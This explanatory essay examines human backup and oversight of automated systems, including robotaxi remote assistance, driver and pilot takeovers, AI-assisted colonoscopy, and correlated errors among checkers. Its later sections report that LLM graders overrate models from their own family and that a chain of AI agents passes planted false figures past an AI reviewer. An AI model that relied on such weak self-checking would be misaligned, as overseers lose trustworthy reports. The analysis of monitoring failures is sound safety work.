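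The formula leaves out the order in which helpers deal with requests. If a stalled taxi is blocking five others, freeing it first may free all six, while helping the others first achieves nothing. Soon after the blackout, Smith speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow beyond what a shortage of helpers would cause. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since set up a form of triage.

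City Supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED that Waymo's support was adequate for everyday use but not for a disaster. The fire and emergency departments wanted their "avoid the area" notices to go straight into Waymo's software, but Cooper wouldn't commit to that at the hearing. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood was more concerned that some helpers work in the Philippines. Jain replied that their location had made no difference. The evidence mostly supports him, since an extra tenth of a second in transmission matters little when the wait is several minutes.

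### Fireworks, flat batteries and new rules

On 4 July 2026, six and a half months after the blackout, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the Independence Day fireworks. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic afterwards, some ran out of power, and tow trucks had to remove several, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Many people in the area also lost mobile phone service. Phil Koopman, who has studied autonomous vehicles for more than 20 years, told the station that a car without communications can't get help, and that even with communications, a few dozen helpers can't free 100 cars at once.

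Waymo attributed the disruption to extreme congestion. The company was not the only cause of the jam. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, points to the large number of private cars, and Uber has a commercial interest in blaming Waymo, its rival.

Waymo's remedies for the blackout would have done little here. A message about dark signals doesn't help a car in a traffic jam, and more helpers can't recharge its battery or restore a phone network. Waymo says in its letter that a car which loses contact with its helpers can keep driving until it finds an appropriate place to pull over. That fallback depends on the street as well as the car, because in gridlock there may be no such place, and the car can't reach one if there is.

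Firefighters and police officers can move a stalled car themselves if its manual override works. Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary that, according to reports, the overrides "did not work as designed" that night. He asked for a working override, more information from companies around major events, and proof that their systems can handle large incidents (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders or driving through crime scenes (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

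A California law, AB 1777, had already given companies until July 2026 to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. At the March hearing, Mahmood compared that limit with the 53 minutes in December. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports that a new state rule adds penalties for companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes. Under that wording, December's ambulance delay would count but a 20-minute delay wouldn't, though 20 minutes is far too long for someone whose heart has stopped.

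Keeping robotaxis away from big events would be simpler. Smith told the station that this could work as a short-term measure in some situations, but not permanently, because emergency room staff and others still have to get to work. This objection will become stronger as more people depend on robotaxis.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Remote helpers need to answer correctly as well as quickly. At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for it. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. After three cars had passed the bus, the taxi sent a helper in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before the helper wrongly replied "No". The taxi then drove past the bus while the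 stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in America. There was no crash. The NTSB hasn't yet determined why the helper answered "No", but the question was badly designed for such a dangerous decision.

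The question asks the remote helper both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. "No" is correct if either is false, so the software can't determine from that reply which of the helper's beliefs to check. Flashing lights are also dark for part of each cycle, so a helper who glances at the wrong moment might see a school bus with no signals.

The helper also can't tell from the question what the taxi will do with the answer. In this case, "No" let the taxi go. If the question had been "Is it safe and legal to pass this stopped vehicle?", a doubtful helper's "No" would have kept the taxi where it was. A good question is worded so that a careless answer is harmless, and it includes a "can't tell" option that also keeps the vehicle still.

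Even a well-phrased question needs a sensible rule for using the answer. Suppose that the software is 90% sure that it has stopped for a loading school bus, and that helpers answer this sort of question wrongly 1% of the time. The odds in favour of a loading bus are 9 to 1 before the answer. A "No" multiplies them by 0.01/0.99, which leaves about 0.09 to 1, a probability of roughly 8%. If passing a loading bus is 10,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the taxi should go only when the probability is below about 0.01%. One helper's "No" is nowhere near enough, and the taxi should wait for the stop arms to fold or ask a second person. (The numbers are invented, and Waymo hasn't published how its software weighs an answer.)

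Every company in Markey's inquiry claimed that its software would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin case casts doubt on this, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues, though the claim may hold for a different type of advice. Software can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but it is much less able to reject a fact that it requested because it could not settle the matter itself. The road past the bus was presumably clear, so the taxi's collision avoidance had no obstacle to react to.

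In its report, the inquiry also asks whether the helper held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Its concern about overseas staff doesn't apply here, since the helper was in Michigan. Time pressure is at least as plausible an explanation. According to Waymo's letter, the company judges helpers on correctness and handling time, and on most days nobody would notice the harm from a slightly hasty answer.

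Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. The taxi had behaved better than all of them until a person advised it, so in this case adding a person made the system less safe. Removing the helpers wouldn't solve the whole problem, because Austin's school district had reported other Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year, and in December 2025 the company had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

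### Fewer crashes and blocked streets

Waymo's best defence is its crash record. In its letter, the company reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. It reports a reduction of 88% in San Francisco. Differences this large would be hard to explain by chance, and a city has good reason to want fewer serious crashes.

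But these statistics count only crashes, so they omit a taxi that holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes without hitting anything. They also come mostly from ordinary days. The fleet has driven millions of miles but has been through very few events that disrupted a large part of a city at once.

A low average can't show how a fleet will cope with such an event. Suppose that each of 3,000 cars stalls on one day in 1,000. If they stall independently, about three stall on a typical day, which tow trucks and helpers can easily handle, and a day with 20 stalled cars should come less than once in a million years. If they all stall together instead, the average is the same, but every few years 3,000 cars stop at once.

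Real fleets are somewhere in between. Human drivers also block junctions in a blackout, but they don't all wait for answers from the same 70 people. Waymo's cars also share software, so a weakness found in several may exist in all of them. In November 2026, California barred the cars from its freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), although only two of the five areas where its cars had used freeways were in California.

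On present evidence, the crashes the cars avoid probably matter more than the streets they block. Human drivers injure people every day, while SFCTA's summary of the blackout lists a delayed ambulance and two obstructed fire crews, but no deaths. That balance could change as the fleet grows. Twice as many cars should prevent about twice as many crashes, but they could send twice as many requests in the next blackout. If the helpers are already at their limit, the extra requests would have to wait.

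## Taking back control when the machine stops coping

A remote helper advises a robotaxi while its software keeps driving. In a takeover, control passes from the machine to a person during operation, and the person then has to drive, fly or diagnose. A human backup makes the system more robust only if they have time to take over and can still do the job.

### Ten seconds on a motorway

A takeover has six steps, which must all fit into the time left before harm occurs. The machine detects that it has reached its limit and alerts the person. The person reorients, decides what to do and acts, and then the vehicle or plant responds.

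Suppose a car is driving itself at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) while its owner reads email, and something is lying in the lane 300 metres ahead. The car will reach it in ten seconds. The times in the table are invented.

| Step | Time taken | Distance left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Car detects that it can't cope | 1.0 s | 270 m |
| Car sounds the alert | 0.5 s | 255 m |
| Driver looks up and takes in the road | 3.0 s | 165 m |
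| Driver decides to brake | 1.5 s | 120 m |
| Driver presses the pedal | 0.5 s | 105 m |
| Car brakes to a stop | 5.0 s | 30 m |

Braking at a = 6 metres per second squared from speed v takes v²/2a, or 75 metres. The car would otherwise cover that distance in v/2a = 2.5 seconds, so braking costs 2.5 of the ten seconds. For an obstacle at distance D, the takeover succeeds if

t(detect) + t(alert) + t(reorient) + t(decide) + t(act) + v/2a < D/v.

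Here the left side comes to 9 seconds and the right side to 10. On a wet road that halves the braking, the left side rises to 11.5 seconds, and the car hits the obstacle at nearly 60 km/h. On a dry road, the driver has at most six seconds for his part. If fog hides the obstacle until it is 150 metres away, he has one second.

### How long drivers need

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of how quickly drivers take back control. Drivers were faster on average when the situation was urgent and when the request came as a sound or vibration, not just a light. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing something that needed their eyes, such as reading email. Age had no consistent effect. Drivers were also faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, so the experiments probably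 underestimate takeover times on the road, where a car owner's last takeover may have been months ago.

Some drivers can take over too late to avoid a crash even when the average driver responds in time. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the synthesis used mean times, that individuals could have taken much longer, and that collisions are outliers. Suppose that drivers have six seconds to take over and need five on average, with a standard deviation of two seconds. If their times follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in four will be too late. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and the standard deviation tend to rise and fall together. If a better alert cut both by 40%, only about one driver in 40 would be too late.

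Martens and Zhang also warn that the synthesis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. A driver who grabs the wheel within a second may swerve into the next lane. Liang (2025) notes that drivers who have more time generally take over later but perform better, so a slow takeover can be a good sign.

### Bainbridge's argument

The person may fail even with time to spare, for reasons that Bainbridge set out in 1983. She was writing mainly about process plants, where operators watch over chemical or power production. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

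1. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operators keep the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, with little thought given to supporting them.
2. One of those tasks is monitoring. Even highly motivated people can't watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. They also can't check, as it happens, a computer that decides faster than they do and on more information.
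3. Another is taking over, which requires a running picture of the process. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture.
4. Skills fade without use. This applies both to physical control and to knowledge of how the process behaves.
5. A takeover usually comes when something is wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

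Bainbridge concludes that automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone already in control could do. Better automation makes this problem worse, because the operator intervenes less often and so gets less practice. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

The first premise is close to a definition of automation, and it is slightly weaker now that machines can do tasks that designers once had to leave to people. The tasks that remain for people are rarer and probably harder. The claims about monitoring and fading skill are easier to test.

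### Better on good days, worse on bad ones

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection reasonable. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, and a higher degree meant that the machine had a higher level of control or did later stages of the work. The analysis used Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings, which is +1 if a higher degree of automation always goes with a higher score and −1 if it always goes with a lower one.

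| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation helped on ordinary tasks but, on average, left people worse at the job when the automation broke down, as Bainbridge would have predicted. The results for situation awareness are less consistent, with five experiments finding a loss, four finding no effect and two finding an improvement.

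The trade-off was much steeper when experimenters moved from automation that analyses information to automation that also selects an action. The correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. That figure appears to rest on only two experiments, so it merits further study but is not yet a basis for design rules.

Tau measures how consistent a trend is, but not its size in seconds or accidents. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in really complex systems. For drivers, at least, the likely cause is that highly automated cars let them turn to other tasks. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers who do so have worse situation awareness than in manual driving.

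### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers dropped the protection that normally keeps a pilot from stalling the aircraft. The captain had left to rest a few minutes earlier, so the two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at night at 35,000 feet.

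The aircraft was still flying normally, and valid speed readings came back within about a minute. But the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection and couldn't work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

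The crew had four minutes, far longer than the ten seconds a driver might have on a motorway, but they spent all of it trying to reorient themselves. The BEA found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The stall warning also misled them. The software treated very low speed readings as invalid and silenced the warning, so it stopped as the stall deepened and came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

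The case fits Bainbridge's argument closely, since the autopilot flew the easy hours and handed over a situation it couldn't handle. But it doesn't show how often such handovers go wrong, and the crews of earlier flights that the BEA examined landed safely after losing their speed readings in cruise.

### Do doctors lose their skill?

The Air France co-pilots may never have learned the skill they needed, so colonoscopy offers a better test of whether people lose skills they once had. Doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the usual measure of their work is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Higher detection rates are associated with fewer later cancers.

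Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and from then on they turned it on or off depending on the date. The researchers could therefore compare the doctors' unaided work before and after they got used to the AI.

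| Period | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Anyone who saw only the last two rows would conclude that AI raised the rate by about three points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group have also got used to working with AI.

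But the number of examinations in the study also rose between the two periods, from 795 to 1,382, after Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and freed capacity. Doctors with nearly twice as many patients may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each search took. Detection was lower than before even in examinations that used the AI, though that difference could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous ones. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Budzyń and colleagues later said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than to settle the matter.

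Two other studies found no such loss. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. In 4,712 matched examinations, detection without AI did not decline. An otherwise enthusiastic editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out that the team included developers of the AI system. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes with concern that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often without the AI, perhaps because it draws attention to trivial growths.

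In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) compared 5,013 colonoscopies that thirteen Norwegian doctors performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
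|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly after removal. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times what they were before, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes a fall as steep as the 0.69 in the Polish study, although the two studies counted different things.

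Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the effect may fade once the AI has gone. A temporary effect seems more plausible than doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience losing their skill in three months. They may have been searching less hard. An eye-tracking experiment that both teams cite found that doctors' eyes move less when AI is marking the screen.

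None of this tests Bainbridge's larger worry about the next generation, because three months, or even three years, is too short. She suspected that the operators of her day were relying on skills they had gained before automation, and that their successors wouldn't have them.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing carried a subsystem called MCAS over from a military tanker to the 737 MAX. It moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor on the side of the aircraft indicated that the nose was too high. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

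The autopilot on the Air France flight disconnected and left the crew to fly, but MCAS kept acting, and the pilots had to take control away from it. According to a 2020 report by a US House committee, Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would respond in four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

The difference in response time matters because MCAS moved the tail by 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The tail would move about 1.1 degrees if a pilot responded in four seconds, and the full 2.5 degrees if the pilot took ten.

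The NTSB explained in 2019 why the assumption was too optimistic. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the tail but not the faulty sensor that caused it. In the real flights, the sensor also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shook the control column. The pilots had to work out which of several apparent problems was the dangerous one, and the Lion Air crew didn't know that MCAS existed.

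Indonesia's investigators concluded in 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were wrong. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew encountered the same fault in the same aircraft. They switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and landed safely, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

The Ethiopian crew also used those switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail stabilizer back by hand. The NTSB and the BEA objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's handling, such as leaving the engines at take-off power. The criticism is fair, but it does little to support Boeing's assumption. A takeover time is only useful in a safety assessment if ordinary crews can achieve it with alarms sounding.

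### One pilot in the cockpit

Aircraft makers and airlines have considered flying large airliners with fewer pilots. In "extended minimum crew operations", one pilot rests during the cruise while the other flies alone. In single-pilot operations, one person flies the whole trip.

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, had the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre study both, and the final report appeared in June 2025. African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes the report's conclusion that nobody can currently demonstrate that the cruise arrangement is as safe as a normal crew. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of one pilot's checks on the other among the unsolved risks. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*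 (2025) reports that EASA then paused its work on the idea.

A resting pilot needs a very long time to take over as backup. She has to wake up, reach the cockpit and work out the state of the flight, possibly while the pilot at the controls is unconscious. EASA's *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”* covers the grogginess that follows waking, together with fatigue and boredom. The captain of Air France 447 had been away for only about ten minutes, and the aircraft had already stalled when he returned.

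The study found a lack of proof that reduced crews are safe, which is weaker than finding that they are dangerous. Air France 447 had two pilots at the controls throughout, so a second pilot does not guarantee safety. Still, the regulator was right to put the burden of proof on those who want to remove a safeguard. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that EASA will reconsider once "smart cockpit" systems can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and provide an automatic backup. By September 2026 the agency was moving towards specific requirements for AI in the cockpit, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

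Rules for flying alone also depend on pilots following them. Godlewski (2026) reports in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* that the FAA withdrew its single-pilot authorisation for certain Cessna Citation business jets that month, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the previous rules.

### More time, more practice or less need for a person

A longer warning is the simplest remedy, and it works well for limits that can be predicted. If the end of a car's permitted road is known in advance, the car can warn the driver two minutes ahead, but it can't do so for an obstacle beyond the range of its sensors. Some failures give early signs, but Bainbridge noted that an automatic controller can mask a developing fault by correcting for it until the fault is beyond control. She wanted automation to report unusual movements as well as outright failure, so that an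 operator would learn that the controller was correcting more than usual before it failed.

Practising manual control can help operators keep their skills. Bainbridge suggested a short period of it in every shift, or a simulator where that is impractical. She also pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies instead of set responses. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduling periods with the AI off and keeping separate records of how doctors perform with and without it.

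A pilot who practises flying by hand on a clear day does the passengers almost no harm, but a doctor who practises without AI may miss findings that it would have helped her detect. Suppose that AI raises her detection rate from 25% to 30%, and that working without it one day in ten saves her from losing six percentage points of unaided skill. Among every 1,000 patients, she examines 100 on practice days and makes about five fewer detections as a result. Her preserved skill adds six detections for every 100 patients she sees while the AI is out of order. The practice therefore increases total detections only if the AI is out of order for more than about 8% of her patients. A hospital with dependable AI should probably have her practise on recorded examinations, unless the skill also helps her notice what the AI misses.

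Another approach keeps the person active all the time, for example by having the machine analyse the situation while the person chooses what to do. The 2014 meta-analysis gives this some support, but the system then loses some of the benefit of automation in routine operation. Token activity doesn't help. Bainbridge observed that people who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also cited a study in which a computer's help made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

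The strongest remedy, where available, is a machine that reaches a safe fallback state without help. On the motorway, a car that brakes fairly gently, at 4 metres per second squared, needs about 113 metres to stop. It can wait for the driver until 6.25 seconds after the obstacle comes into view and then brake by itself. Nearly half of the drivers in the earlier example would still be reorienting at that point, but the car would stop safely without them. The driver would only have to get the car moving again, with no deadline.

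How long a system waits for a person to take over has to suit the danger. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, if the driver doesn't respond to an ordinary takeover request, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting its fallback manoeuvre. That wait is suitable when the car is approaching the end of a road where the system is permitted, but it would be too long when a collision is imminent, so the regulation has a separate requirement for the car to respond to imminent collisions.

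Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. For failures that unfold within seconds, she argued that a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs, and that engineers shouldn't build the plant if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Some aircraft systems can shut down in flight, even though the whole aircraft can't. Boeing's revised MCAS, for example, compares two sensors and switches itself off if they disagree. On Air France 447, a system that held pitch and engine power steady for the minute when there were no valid airspeed readings would probably have been enough to prevent the crash.

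A fallback state moves the risk elsewhere if the designer hasn't considered where the machine will end up. Robotaxis that stop safely can still block an ambulance, and a car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle for the drivers behind it.

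## Errors that people and machines share

A backup helps only if it still works when the main system has failed. On 13 November 2026 the FAA stopped every departing flight in the United States for more than four hours. A contractor had been replacing copper lines with fibre at a remote site, and a router there began flooding the other routers in the air traffic control network. The FAA had backup communications, but they ran on the same network. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards that were meant to be separate.

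The FAA had extended an AI planning system to the whole country three days before its outage, but officials did not link the two, according to Roda in *When nobody checks the work*. The day before the FAA's outage, Microsoft's cloud office services had gone down worldwide for about a day. Microsoft said that AI agents weren't involved and traced the failure to a fault from an earlier network upgrade, which lay dormant until a later change exposed it. Networks had common-mode failures long before they had AI, and an investigator who starts by suspecting the AI may be slow to look for faults in the network itself.

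### What a second checker adds

Suppose that two checkers examine the same outputs and each misses a share p of the errors. If their misses are independent, both miss p² of the errors. If their misses have correlation r, both miss

p² + r·p(1 − p).

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, both will miss the same error 1% of the time when their misses are independent, and 5.5% of the time when the correlation between their misses is 0.5. With that correlation, an organisation that assumed independence would expect 10 in every 1,000 errors to get past both checkers, but on average 55 would.

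Dividing the formula by p gives p + r(1 − p), the share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses. Here that share is 55%, so although the second checker catches 90% of all errors, she catches only 45% of those the first checker misses.

Adding more checkers may not help much if they tend to miss the same errors. In a simple model, each checker misses an error with probability p. With probability r, the checkers all miss it or all catch it, and otherwise they work independently. The chance that all n checkers miss the error is r·p + (1 − r)·pⁿ. If p is 10% and r is 0.5, two checkers both miss an error 5.5% of the time. Adding a third lowers this to 5.05%, and no number of checkers can bring it below 5%. Halving r, the correlation between checkers, lowers the figure for two checkers to 3.25%.

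Checkers can also miss the same errors without a shared fault, because some errors are hard for everybody to spot. Suppose that half of all errors are so obvious that nobody misses them, and that each checker independently misses 20% of the rest. Each checker then misses 10% of all errors, but both miss the same 2%, twice the 1% we would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

### Models with the same blind spots

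Two agents built on one language model are likely to share its mistakes. Buying the second model from another company reduces the shared mistakes less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models on one leaderboard answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

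Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on errors more often. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, which limits how well two highly accurate models can check each other.

The correlation r in the formula describes how often two models fail on the same question, while this agreement rate describes how often they give the same wrong answer when both fail. Both matter, because people can at least notice a problem when the two answers differ. If two models are both wrong on 5.5% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, then 3.3% of all questions get a wrong answer with no disagreement to warn anybody.

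Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others. The graders overrated models that were less accurate than they were, partly because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same ones. The effect was especially strong for models from the grader's own company or model family.

Polling many models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but with so many models, lucky guesses inflate that figure. The vote also weighted weak and strong models equally, so shared mistakes probably account for only part of its poor result.

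Tests like these can exaggerate how much models have in common. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in a study had got wrong, and traced some of the agreement to flaws in the test. If an answer key is wrong, models that give the right answer appear to share an error. This might also explain some of the extra correlation among accurate models, because bad questions account for a larger share of a model's apparent mistakes when it makes fewer real ones.

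### The Minab strike

People and machines that reason differently will still fail together if they rely on the same outdated data. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, an air strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, mostly children.

Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI contributed to the strike on an Iranian primary school, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. US intelligence had identified the site as a military facility years before. Later commercial satellite images showed that its use had changed, with brightly coloured walls and a football pitch visible by 2018. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

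Some staff at Central Command, which directed the operation, had expected their software to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. They used the Maven Smart System, an intelligence platform made by Palantir. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are right, nobody had been assigned to check the age of the data, and the staff didn't know that.

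Erfan (2026) notes in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that these findings come from a Bloomberg investigation, which cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The headline overstates the findings, in which reliance on AI is one cause among several. Keating describes Maven's part in the strike as an open question. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the review's results in July. By late September, the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility.

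On the reported facts, another analyst or program working from the main database would have started from the same mistake, so r is close to 1 for this kind of error, however clever the checkers are. The analysts who looked at newer images in 2019 provided an independent check and got the right answer, but it didn't reach the people choosing targets. Keating reports that Palantir has since upgraded Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. This should help when Maven has newer information to compare with the old record, but otherwise it can at best warn that the record is old.

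### Reviewers who know that someone else is checking

Social loafing is the tendency of people to put less effort into a task when they share it. People pull less hard on a rope, for example, when others are pulling too. Among checkers, this can cancel the benefit of adding a second person. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which people monitoring an automated chemical plant in pairs each checked the automation less than people working alone did. In one experiment, the two together checked no more of its decisions than one person would have alone.

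Cymek's own experiments had more encouraging results. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for a rare target, the letter E hidden in visual noise among similar-looking Fs. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. Paired inspectors did not slack when neither could see the other's marks. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%. Pairs also raised nearly twice as many false alarms, though false alarms were very rare in both groups.

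In another experiment, the second inspectors saw marks they believed came from their partner. Cymek scripted these marks so that the partner seemed excellent for three-quarters of the session and then missed everything. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for the first inspectors. However, they were not significantly worse than people working alone at finding the targets the scripted partner missed, and pairs again found far more targets than individuals.

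People may miss more errors when a machine has checked the work first. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 students to search circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards that a robot arm appeared to have inspected already, with the defects marked. The robot's marks were perfect until the last quarter of the session, when it missed five defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and students working after the robot found 3.3.

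The two groups spent about the same time searching and uncovered about the same area of the boards, so a manager who monitored only those measures would not have noticed a problem. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people paired with the robot were looking without really taking in what they saw.

The experiment was small, with only five defects per person, so it should be repeated. Having a person check the robot's work still helped. The robot missed 5 of 96 defects, and an average of 1.7 also got past the person, while people working alone missed about 19. But if the person had stayed as alert as those working alone, only about 0.8 would have got through, so the lapse in attention roughly doubled the number of missed defects.

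### How an error travels down a chain

In a chain, each agent or person works from the previous one's output, and an error becomes harder to recognise as it passes down the chain. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four AI agents to write financial reports. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer checked the result for consistency. Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the researcher agent's output.

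In one example, the false figure put Boeing's cost of sales at $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst used it to calculate that costs had risen by 8.3%. The writer attributed the rise to supply chain disruption, which made the false figure more believable. The reviewer, who had no access to the filings, approved the report as well reasoned.

A separate language model, asked to flag suspicious claims without seeing the filings, detected 72% of the false figures in the researcher's output and 51% of those in the final report. Detection fell most when the analyst turned raw figures into calculated ones.

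Singh and Pawar also tested a program that compared figures with the correct ones. With no check, 61% of the false figures remained at the end. With one check at the end, 58% remained, and with a check after every handover, 16%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the final check could only detect errors, while the earlier checks also passed corrections on. Still, catching a false figure before anyone builds on it is easier than removing it and its effects from a finished report.

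The three checks between agents also illustrate the correlation formula. Separately, they caught 75%, 52% and 11% of the false figures. If their misses had been independent, they would have caught 89% together. They caught 77%, only two percentage points more than the first check alone. All three used the same matching rule, which could fail when an agent rounded a number or changed its units.

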